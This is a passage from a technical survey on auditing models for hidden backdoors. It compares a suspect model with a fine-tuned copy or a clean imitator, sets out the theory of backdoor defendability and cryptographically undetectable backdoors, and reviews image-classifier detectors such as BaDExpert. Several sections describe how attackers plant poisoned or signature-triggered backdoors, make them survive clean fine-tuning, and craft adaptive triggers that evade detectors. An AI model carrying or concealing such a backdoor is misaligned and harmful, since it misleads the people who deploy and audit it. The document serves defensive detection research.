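When the suspect gives the backdoor output a probability close to 1, the auditor's score is close to the copy's backdoor loss. This is because the KL divergence from suspect to copy is then close to the negative logarithm of the copy's probability for that output, which is the backdoor loss. We can therefore learn a good deal about the scores of triggered inputs from research on removing backdoors, even though the researchers never ran the auditor's test.

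Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors on all the clean images they had, then measured the losses along the line from the original weights ($t=0$) through the fine-tuned weights ($t=1$) to $t=2$. The backdoor loss stayed low up to the fine-tuned weights for every attack except BadNets. Beyond that point it rose substantially, while the clean loss hardly changed. An auditor could likewise double the change in the weights and score the pool again, which would take almost no extra compute. Ordinary scores would grow too, so she would also have to double the weight change in the clean controls.

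### What makes clean fine-tuning weaken a backdoor

Before 2025, most of the controlled evidence came from small image classifiers, and the results vary widely. Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both tested seven of the same attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same network design and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before fine-tuning, every backdoor worked on at least 89% of triggered images. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

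| Attack | Trigger | ASR in the 2023 paper | ASR in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| SIG | Wave pattern over the image | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| SSBA | Different, nearly invisible pattern for each image | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| Blended | Second picture mixed in | 82.2% | 96.1% |
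| LF | Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 93.9% | 78.4% |

In both papers, fine-tuning nearly eliminates the patch backdoor and leaves Blended, LF and SSBA mostly working, but the results for the Input-aware attack disagree completely. How the attacker trained the network, or how the defender fine-tuned it, can therefore matter as much as the type of trigger. More clean data did not reliably help. When Wei and colleagues used all their clean images, most backdoors other than BadNets survived, yet with 5% of the data the Input-aware backdoor almost disappeared.

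The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the share of training examples that were poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) varied this share from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning worked well when at least 10% of the examples were poisoned and mostly failed at 5% or below. With 1% poisoned, the BadNets attack still succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images after fine-tuning. Higher learning rates helped slightly against the Blended attack but reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

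Min and colleagues trace the difference to the network's features, the numbers that its final layer receives. In their plots for the Blended attack, triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning rate but were mixed with ordinary images of the target class at 1%. To test this explanation, they replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained the rest of the network, which forced the features to change. Across four attacks at the two lowest poisoning rates, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean images was 0.8 percentage points lower. Their final method, feature shift tuning, retrains the whole network and adds a penalty that pushes the new final layer away from the old one.

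These results conflict with other work on the poisoning rate. In the theorem by Li and colleagues, heavier poisoning can require more fine-tuning. *Pick your Poison* also argues that poisoning more examples makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. That paper's repair method pushes the model's features away from their original values, so the two groups may be describing different kinds of robustness. But in the 2023 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the Blended backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning at a 10% poisoning rate, at which Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked. An auditor should not infer from a missing split that the attacker poisoned either few or many examples.

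Sharpness-aware fine-tuning counteracts the small gradients. Before each step, Zhu and colleagues' method finds the small change in the weights that most increases the clean loss, then calculates the gradient at the changed weights. The model fits the data less well there, so $1-p_i$ is larger. The method also changes larger weights more, and neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights. Across ten attacks, the average ASR was 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. The method is therefore an attractive way to produce the fine-tuned copy, but an auditor would still have to check how much it changes clean models.

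An attacker can make a backdoor more resistant to fine-tuning by placing it in a flat region, where the curvature $H$ is small and the weights can move further before the backdoor loss rises. Wei and colleagues trained BadNets backdoors this way. As they increased the setting that controls flatness, the ASR rose from 26% to 71% after ordinary fine-tuning and from 18% to 55% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Their own method, which moves the final layer as far from its original weights as the clean loss allows, kept the ASR below 2%. However, their Blended backdoors trained for flatness were easier to weaken than the ordinary Blended backdoor in the table, so flatness does not fully explain a backdoor's resistance.

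Language models have weights that many clean examples never use. Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and an embedding gets a gradient only when its word appears in the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Fine-mixing* (2022) that a small clean dataset may not include a rare trigger word. They fine-tuned backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, on sets of 64 clean reviews, and the average ASR stayed at practically 100% on all three sentiment datasets. Backdoors triggered by whole sentences without rare words survived just as well, so unchanged embeddings cannot be the full explanation. Sixty-four examples may also have been too few. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuning on 20,000 clean reviews did weaken a backdoor, although the model and the attack were different.

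### Do the two behaviours occupy separate directions?

More recent work looks at the overlap between backdoor and ordinary behaviour, which is the inner product in the small-gradient formula. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier research that identified orthogonal gradients for the two tasks as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. In *BaDExpert* (2023), Xie, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on deliberately mislabelled clean images could destroy a network's ordinary abilities and leave its backdoor intact.

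*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) treats the two behaviours as separate tasks, each with a task vector, the change in the weights that produces it. When weights are fully disentangled, adding or subtracting a task vector affects the model only on that task's inputs, so anyone who has the backdoor's vector can subtract it to remove the backdoor. But if clean fine-tuning only adds more of the ordinary task's vector, the outputs on triggered inputs do not change, and an auditor with only clean data cannot detect the backdoor by comparing outputs.

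*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of forgetting to this problem. Earlier work on forgetting had found that a new task damages an old one more when the two are closely aligned. The paper concludes that a task meant to erase a backdoor must align with the backdoor and be orthogonal to ordinary behaviour. Clean fine-tuning does nearly the reverse, because it repeats the ordinary task. This is a serious objection to the simple forgetting argument, because it means that clean fine-tuning won't necessarily erase a backdoor just because the backdoor shares weights with the ordinary task.

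Min and colleagues blame the failure of fine-tuning on entanglement rather than separation, but the sign of the inner product may reconcile the two explanations. If triggered images have nearly the same features as ordinary images of the target class, training that makes the model more confident in that class could also strengthen the backdoor. Fine-tuning would then fail whether the inner product is zero or positive. Neither paper tests this explanation, and similarity between features is only a rough guide to the inner product between gradients.

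The 2026 paper also shows that a backdoor can remain in a model even when its ASR is low. After three specialized repair methods, a few epochs of fine-tuning on data with a small number of poisoned samples brought the ASR back above 80% in most cases. The same fine-tuning did not raise the ASR of clean models to a similar level. An auditor can still detect a backdoor that survives fine-tuning on clean data, as long as the fine-tuning weakens it.

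In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) create the missing overlap by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger in a language model, then training the model to respond normally to that trigger. They report that this also substantially weakens the unknown backdoor. They attribute this to similarities in how backdoors with the same goal change the model's activations. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the cosine similarity between these changes in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

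However, these similarities come from models that learned both backdoors in the same training run, so the backdoors may have more in common than backdoors from separate runs would. The researchers acknowledge that similar outputs could also explain part of the similarity. The defender also has to know the attacker's goal, which an auditor looking for any hidden behaviour doesn't know.

### Imitation by a clean model

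The auditor can avoid the problem of removing the backdoor by training a model that never had it. Haselhorst and colleagues start from a public model that they assume is clean and adjust its weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$
\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\text{imitator}}(x;\theta) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|^2
$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, and the sum covers $N$ harmless prompts. The suspect's weights never change. Since the prompts do not set off the hidden behaviour, the imitator learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests and gets no examples of how it handles triggered ones.

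With an imitator, a zero inner product helps the auditor because it means that clean data cannot teach the imitator the backdoor, whereas with a fine-tuned copy it means that clean data cannot remove the backdoor. The method therefore does not depend on whether fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor in the suspect.

The starting model needs to be clean, because otherwise it may share the backdoor. If ordinary prompts also set off the suspect's hidden computation, the imitator learns that computation and the difference disappears. A backdoor that overlaps strongly with ordinary behaviour might be partly copied.

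The two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as having learned to refuse different requests. Haselhorst and colleagues train a whole network as the imitator, rather than fit a fixed linear mapping between the two models' activations, so that it can learn more of these differences. They acknowledge that some differences remain when the starting model is not an ancestor of the suspect, and that they have no formal way to distinguish these from tampering. They compare activations, but the same reasoning applies to an imitator trained on output probabilities.

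### What the scores should look like

If forgetting is strong enough, the scores of triggered inputs should stay low at first and then rise quickly. A very confident backdoor output can weaken somewhat without producing a high score, so triggered inputs may not stand out in the first checkpoints. In later checkpoints, they should score increasingly higher than other inputs, while the scores of clean controls should stay in one group.

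Under the small-gradient argument, triggered inputs do not form a high-scoring group and may even score lower than average. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of every input's preferred output by 0.5. An ordinary input that gives its preferred output a probability of 70% then scores 0.028 nats, while a triggered input at 98% scores 0.003. The low score does not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary inputs with equally confident predictions score just as low.

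If curvature holds the backdoor in place, the usual amount of fine-tuning doesn't separate the scores of triggered inputs from those of ordinary ones, but moving the weights further in the same direction may. The auditor will see a separation only if the scores of triggered inputs rise faster, which is less likely if the attacker found a flat region.

If a public model is instead trained to imitate the suspect, the two differ on many prompts at first, so scores on ordinary prompts start high and fall as the imitator learns. Scores on triggered prompts should stay high no matter how firmly the backdoor is fixed in the suspect, and scores on prompts close in meaning to the trigger should end up in between.

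## What can be proved about comparing a model with one learned from clean data?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently detect backdoor triggers for functions in that class. The defender trains a new function to imitate the suspect and checks whether the two agree. This is a variant of the auditor's test, because the new function starts from scratch rather than from the suspect's weights.

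### The game between attacker and defender

The theorem is about a game played with functions from a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
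3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but the probability that it differs on a random input from $\mathcal{D}$ can be at most $\varepsilon$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects what she received. She wins if she accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one.

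The defender gets a complete description of the function and as many other inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ as she wants. The function she received labels these inputs, so if it has a backdoor, a few of the labels may be wrong. She never sees the other function. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with $1/2$ for guessing.

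The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, he could pick the function that returns 1 on $x^*$, then pick an $f^*$ that returns 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always receive a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, so she could only guess which case she was in. This attack works by removing the 1 at $x^*$ from the original function, and the attacker can't plan that if he has to choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random.

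### VC dimension and the limit for any defender

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, functions that return 1 above some cut-off on a number line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0.

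On a shattered set, knowing the labels of some points doesn't help a learner predict the others. A learner needs fewer examples to predict the remaining labels when the VC dimension is lower.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the VC dimension $d$ almost completely determines how well she can do. Christiano and colleagues proved that her best guaranteed probability of winning lies between two limits, as long as these are above one half:

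$$
1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon \;\le\; P(\text{win}) \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\,\varepsilon
$$

She can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects far less than $1/d$ of the inputs.

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes a shattered set of $d$ points, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. He labels the rare points at random, then flips the label of the one that becomes the trigger. The labels after the flip are as random as the originals, so the defender can only guess when she receives a rare point.

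### The learn-and-compare proof

The lower limit comes from a method that does not use the suspect's internal workings. The defender draws $m-1$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, labels them with the suspect, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input being tested. She repeats this $r$ times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect's output on it.

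When the defender is given the trigger, a prediction of the original label $f(x^*)$ can be wrong for two reasons. The sample may include an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original, which happens with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$. The learner may also make a mistake even though all the labels in the sample are correct, which happens with probability at most $d/m$ for the learning algorithm used in the proof.

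A larger sample reduces the learner's mistakes but is more likely to include a backdoored label. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$ to keep the probability of including one at or below one fifth. A one-fifth chance would be too high for a single prediction, but the samples are independent, so the majority vote is very unlikely to fail for this reason.

Suppose the VC dimension is 10, the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, and the defender takes 2,000 votes:

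| Quantity | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in each sample | $m-1$ | 20,000 |
| Chance that a sample includes a backdoored label | $(m-1)\varepsilon$ | 20% |
| Chance that the learner errs when all labels are right | $d/m$ | 0.05% |
| Chance of rejecting a clean pair | $2d/m$ | 0.10% |
| Chance of accepting a backdoored pair | $4d/m + e^{-r/200}$ | 0.20% |

The defender wins at least 99.8% of the time, but she needs 40 million labelled inputs to do so because each vote requires a new sample. No method can guarantee a win rate above 99.9955%.

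This success rate is less impressive outside the game, where far fewer than half of the inputs contain a trigger. In a pool of a million inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, the backdoor would affect about ten, while the bound allows up to 1,000 false alarms. Rarer triggers do not improve this ratio, because the bound on false alarms falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and so always allows about $10d$ false alarms per affected input.

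The learning algorithm that gives these numbers takes exponential time. To get a practical method, Christiano and colleagues replace it with a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner. The user chooses an error rate and a failure probability. For every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, the learner then produces a function that stays within that error rate, except with at most that failure probability. The learner is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the chosen error rate and failure probability get smaller.

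The rest of the proof is nearly the same. For confidence $1-\delta$, the defender sets both the error rate and the failure probability to $\delta/12$ and uses just over $200\log(1/\delta)$ votes. For 99% confidence, that means an error rate of 0.08% and 922 votes. The backdoor must also be rare enough that a sample large enough to learn the function usually contains no backdoored labels. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

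### When detection is easier than learning

The converse does not hold in general. With decision trees, a defender can avoid learning altogether when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defender only has to count the different bits the tree checks along the way, and she rejects if the count is too high.

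For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the defender rejects an input if its path checks 17 or more bits, which happens for at most 1% of random inputs in any such tree. Suppose the original tree checks $a$ bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree checks $b$. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all of those bits, and at least a $2^{-(a+b)}$ fraction of inputs do. If the backdoor may affect at most one input in ten billion, $a+b$ must be at least 34. The original tree probably checks 16 bits or fewer, in which case the backdoored tree checks at least 18 and the defender rejects the trigger.

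This takes no more time than running the tree once and needs no samples. As far as the researchers know, no one has shown whether any efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer. An auditor who compares only outputs does not use this evidence. But mechanistic defences can also fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that is triggered by a single input. Every combination of signals that any of the formula's gates receives occurs for at least an eighth of random inputs, so checking the gates one by one does not reveal the trigger.

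### Cryptographic limits on detection

No efficient defence exists for sufficiently rich classes if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues proved this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates). The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that circuits can be obfuscated efficiently, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was obfuscated.

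In the proof, the original circuit computes outputs that look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key, which gives no usable information about the correct output on the trigger, and a hard-coded wrong output for the trigger. After obfuscation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even though she has the whole circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power could still win, because the two functions differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

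An auditor usually has a harder task than the defender in the game, because nobody gives her a suspicious input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature as the trigger. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. If one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

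This result means that comparing outputs would not expose the backdoor even if the auditor had a perfect reference model. If she compared the suspect with the original classifier on a billion inputs, she would almost certainly find no difference unless someone with the key had supplied one of them. With a triggered input, she would need only one comparison to find a difference.

The signature backdoor may be visible to someone who examines the network's weights. For certain networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an efficient observer who has all the weights and training data. These proofs rely on different assumptions, and the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that some backdoors in deep networks are undetectable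 even with unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the theorem about defenders with unlimited computing power, because those defenders receive the trigger and only have to recognize it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any neural network can be matched by another of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. This is an extreme case of the small-gradient argument. The auditor's fine-tuned copy would be identical to the suspect, so every divergence score would be exactly zero, which would itself be suspicious because clean controls normally change a little. The proof also uses units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, unlike those in most modern networks. A signature backdoor can be less conspicuous, since the part that checks signatures may get no gradient while the rest of the network trains normally.

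An attacker who can only poison the training labels has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) points out that any training procedure that installs a trigger condition from labelled examples also learns that condition. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore run the same procedure to learn it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. Attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together when the condition was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples already marked as triggered or not, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has none.

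A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) give the example of a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To find $x+y$ safely, the user picks a random number $r$, asks for $(x+r)+(y-r)$, and repeats this several times, keeping the most common answer. Similar methods work for polynomials, but it is unclear whether natural language has any structure that would allow this. Alam and Saalmann also caution that much of the theory assumes cryptography far more efficient than exists today.

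### From a fresh model to a fine-tuned copy

In the learn-and-compare proof, the new function can acquire a backdoor only through the labels in its sample, whereas a fine-tuned copy starts with any backdoor the suspect has. Repeating the test does not help if fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, because even 2,000 fine-tuned copies will all agree with the suspect on the trigger, and the majority vote will be to accept.

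The source of the labels also matters. In the game, the suspect labels the samples, so the new function learns the suspect's ordinary mistakes too, and these don't cause false alarms. Fine-tuning needs labels from another source, because the suspect's own labels would hardly change the copy. The copy may therefore also differ from the suspect on inputs that the suspect got wrong for ordinary reasons.

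Christiano and colleagues analysed a second method that stays closer to the suspect. The defender draws a single function $h$ at random, with functions that behave like the suspect $f'$ being more likely:

$$
Q_{f'}(h) \propto P(h)\, e^{-m\,|h-f'|}
$$

Here $P$ is a set of starting probabilities, $|h-f'|$ is the probability that the two functions disagree on an input from $\mathcal{D}$, and $m$ controls how close $h$ is likely to be to $f'$. The defender rejects if $h$ and the suspect disagree on the given input. With a suitable $P$, this works nearly as well as voting. The researchers suggest approximating it by adding random noise to the suspect's weights, which would avoid training from scratch.

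The proof depends on the fact that a small change to the suspect has only a limited effect on which functions are likely:

$$
Q_{f^*}(h) \le e^{2m\varepsilon}\, Q_f(h)
$$

With $m = 1/\varepsilon$, a function is at most about 7.4 times as likely to come up when the defender starts from the backdoored function as when she starts from the clean one. So if functions with the backdoor are very unlikely to come up from the clean function, they are also unlikely to come up from the backdoored one. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee. A backdoor like the Blended attack's can survive in the fine-tuned copy, while fine-tuning a clean network on the same data should not introduce one.

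The theorem also assumes that the trigger comes from the same distribution as the samples, but a real attacker can choose a string unlike anything in the auditor's data. A new model might disagree with the suspect on that string, but it might also disagree on many other strange inputs, and the bound on false alarms does not cover those inputs.

The guarantee is also hard to use for large models. The bound is better than guessing only when the backdoor affects less than $1/(30d)$ of inputs, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If $d$ is one billion, that is fewer than one input in 30 billion, and each vote would require more than six billion labelled inputs. These are worst-case figures, and real networks often learn from far fewer examples. But even one training run from scratch may cost more than the auditor can afford.

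Haselhorst and colleagues trained their imitator from a public model, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. But the imitator retains knowledge and behaviors from the public model's earlier training, so the theorem's error bounds do not apply to it.

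## What have experiments on image classifiers shown?

Xie and colleagues came closest to trying the plain output comparison on image classifiers, in a side experiment for their detector, BaDExpert. The detector uses two altered copies of the suspect model, one fine-tuned on correctly labelled images and the other on deliberately mislabelled ones. In the side experiment, they measured how well the first copy alone picks out triggered images.

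### The fine-tuned copy on its own

Their score is the copy's confidence in the label $\hat{y}$ that the suspect chose:

$$
c(x) = p_{\text{copy}}(\hat{y} \mid x)
$$

A low score is suspicious. When the suspect model assigns its predicted labels probabilities near 1, the score ranks images in nearly the same order as KL divergence does.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave it a Blended backdoor by mixing a Hello Kitty picture into 0.3% of the training images. The AUROC for separating triggered images from ordinary ones was 96.35% with 2,000 trusted images for fine-tuning, but fell below 90% with fewer than 1,000. The higher figure means that, on average, about 365 of 10,000 ordinary images would rank above a triggered one.

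The comparison's success is surprising because Zhu and colleagues found that the Blended backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Xie and colleagues started fine-tuning at 0.1, the same rate they had started with when first training the network. The copy's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the first pass or two through the data, then recovered to about 80%. The suspect's accuracy was 94%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least about 14% of ordinary images. Fine-tuning at such a high rate partly rebuilds the network, which makes the test more like the learn-and-compare proof, where the new function is learned from scratch.

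Xie and colleagues also tried copies repaired in four other ways, against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Before repair, average accuracy was 93.2% and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.2%.

| How they repaired the copy | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | AUROC using this copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning neurons that clean images rarely activate | 82.1% | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| MOTH, which reconstructs triggers and trains against them | 90.9% | 34.9% | 80.5% |
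| Neural Cleanse, another method based on reconstructed triggers | 92.8% | 29.6% | 88.6% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a teacher copy and trains a second copy to match its activations | 86.1% | 6.7% | 97.0% |

The comparison detects triggered images better when the repair removes more of the backdoor, as assumed in the forgetting argument. The repaired copy's accuracy matters less, since the NAD copies lost about seven percentage points of accuracy and still gave the best detection.

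Pruning left the BadNets backdoor working on every triggered image, and the AUROC for that attack was 10.1%, far worse than guessing. The pruned copy's confidence in the backdoor's label stayed high while its confidence on ordinary images fell, so triggered images looked more normal than most others. An auditor who checked only the most suspicious images would have missed them.

Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor also depends on the dataset. Mu and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a baseline on CIFAR-10, the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, using clean data equal to about 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

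| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.5% | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Blended | 11.3% | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| SIG | 4.1% | 36.3% | 42.1% |
| WaNet | 12.8% | 4.2% | 77.5% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor but left the BadNets backdoor, which uses a small patch as its trigger, intact. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, small patches were the easiest triggers to remove, so an auditor could not have predicted from those results which of the two backdoors the test would miss. When Mu and colleagues first fine-tuned on images altered to make the suspect model misclassify them, the attack success rate fell to 5.3% or less for every attack on all three datasets.

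### Ranking images by how much their predictions change

Mu and colleagues also used their purified model to sort images, in a procedure they call Progressive Backdoor Erasing. It can start without any trusted data. The defender has the suspect and its training set, knows that some of the images may be poisoned, and takes a random sample of them to purify the model. She then compares the logits of the two models on every training image. Logits are the raw numbers, one for each class, that a classifier converts into probabilities. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

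$$
S(x) = \frac{a_{\text{suspect}}(x) \cdot a_{\text{purified}}(x)}{\|a_{\text{suspect}}(x)\|\,\|a_{\text{purified}}(x)\|}
$$

The next round of purification uses the images with the highest similarity. Early rounds keep the top 10% or 20% of images, and later rounds keep up to 70%.

An overall loss of confidence doesn't affect cosine similarity. If purification halves every logit, the probabilities move closer together and the KL divergence rises, but the cosine stays at 1. This could help when fine-tuning lowers a model's confidence on all inputs. However, adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine without changing any probability.

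For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the average precision of the ranking rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over successive rounds of purification. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each correct image, the share of images ranked at or above it that are correct, and then averaging those shares. Mu and colleagues describe the task as finding clean images, but the scores probably measure how well the ranking finds poisoned ones, because with 10% of the images poisoned, even the worst possible ranking would score 0.74 at finding clean images. If so, the first round did only a little better than a random order, which would score 0.10, and most of the success came from repeating the purification.

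This evidence comes from one attack, in a set where one image in ten carried the trigger. The purified model also trained on some of the images it then ranked, so poisoned images that slip through can preserve the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets backdoor still had an attack success rate of 11.3% after the procedure was run without trusted data, compared with 1.1% when clean data were available. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to install a visible trigger. The backdoor could likewise survive fine-tuning if an auditor's trusted data contain a few triggered examples.

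### Fine-tuning on the wrong labels

To make BaDExpert's second copy of the suspect model, Xie and colleagues change the label of each clean image to the next class in the list, then fine-tune the copy on these wrong labels for one pass at a low learning rate. In all 12 attacks, the copy lost much of its ordinary accuracy, typically about 50 percentage points, while the ASR hardly changed. An image therefore probably contains a trigger if this copy agrees with the suspect about it, instead of disagreeing.

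The small-gradient argument helps explain why training on wrong labels can work when ordinary fine-tuning does not. Suppose the suspect model gives the right class a probability of 99%. The gradient from a correct label is then scaled by $1-p = 0.01$. A wrong label has a probability of at most 1%, so its factor is at least 0.99, about 100 times as large. Training on wrong labels therefore damages ordinary behaviour quickly, even at a low learning rate. If the backdoor depends on different weight changes, this training leaves it intact, so the lack of overlap that makes ordinary fine-tuning fail helps the defender here.

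The learning rate still has to be low. At ten times the default setting, the copy lost both its accuracy and its backdoor. Earlier work on a repair method also found that training on wrong labels destroyed both, and Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the learning rate. A defender can choose the rate without knowing the trigger by watching the copy's accuracy on clean images.

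On the Blended attack, the mislabelled copy alone reached an AUROC of 96.76%, practically the same as the correctly fine-tuned copy. BaDExpert combines them by dividing one confidence by the other:

$$
r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{copy}}(\hat{y} \mid x)}{p_{\text{mislabelled}}(\hat{y} \mid x)}
$$

Low ratios are suspicious. Suppose three images give these confidences in the suspect's label:

| | Correctly fine-tuned copy | Mislabelled copy | Ratio |
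|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered image | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary image | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary image that the fine-tuned copy gets wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The copy fine-tuned on correct labels is not enough to distinguish the first image from the last, because its label differs from the suspect model's for both. Adding the copy fine-tuned on wrong labels makes it possible to distinguish them, and so avoids many of the false alarms that occur because fine-tuning reduces ordinary accuracy.

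The Neyman–Pearson lemma would make this ratio the best possible test if both confidences were accurate probabilities, one for ordinary data and the other for triggered data. The confidences are not accurate probabilities, so Xie and colleagues adjusted the formula after looking at how clean and triggered images were distributed. They illustrate this with the WaNet attack, which is also in their evaluation. An auditor has no triggered images to guide such an adjustment, although the same formula worked on the other attacks without further changes.

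Across the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 99.0% and the lowest was 96.1%. The best of four competing input detectors averaged 83.5%. With a threshold that rejected 1% of ordinary images, the average attack success rate fell to 5.1%. The AUROC was almost 100% for seven attacks on GTSRB and for five backdoored ImageNet models, including a vision transformer. However, detection of the Blended attack dropped to 91.2% with 200 trusted images and to 72.9% with 100. The main experiments required 63 trained models.

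Adding the mislabelled copy helped most when the other copy still contained the backdoor. For the pruned copies in the table, it raised the average AUROC from 58.6% to 96.3%. But with three of the four repair methods, it made detection slightly worse for ISSBA, an attack whose nearly invisible trigger differs from image to image.

An attacker who knows about the method can weaken detection much more. Xie and colleagues searched for new triggers that still activate the suspect's backdoor but on which the mislabelled copy has little confidence. Against these triggers, the average AUROC was 87.0% for a BadNets model in the paper's main results and 57.6% for a Blended model in the appendix. The worst case was 36.4%, with an attack success rate of 96.7% and a trigger equivalent to painting over about 59 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

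### Reconstructing the trigger first

An auditor whose pool contains no triggers could try to construct one from the suspect and its repaired copy. *Pick your Poison* does this with a method called calibrated trigger inversion. For each class, the method starts with a random pattern and adjusts it so that the suspect assigns patterned images to that class while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a search that used only the suspect produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, so it was reasonable for the model to label the images "airplane".

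The verdict depends on the highest anomaly score over all classes. The published pseudocode subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy from the suspect's success rate, which would give a perfect backdoor a score close to zero. This is probably a notation mistake.

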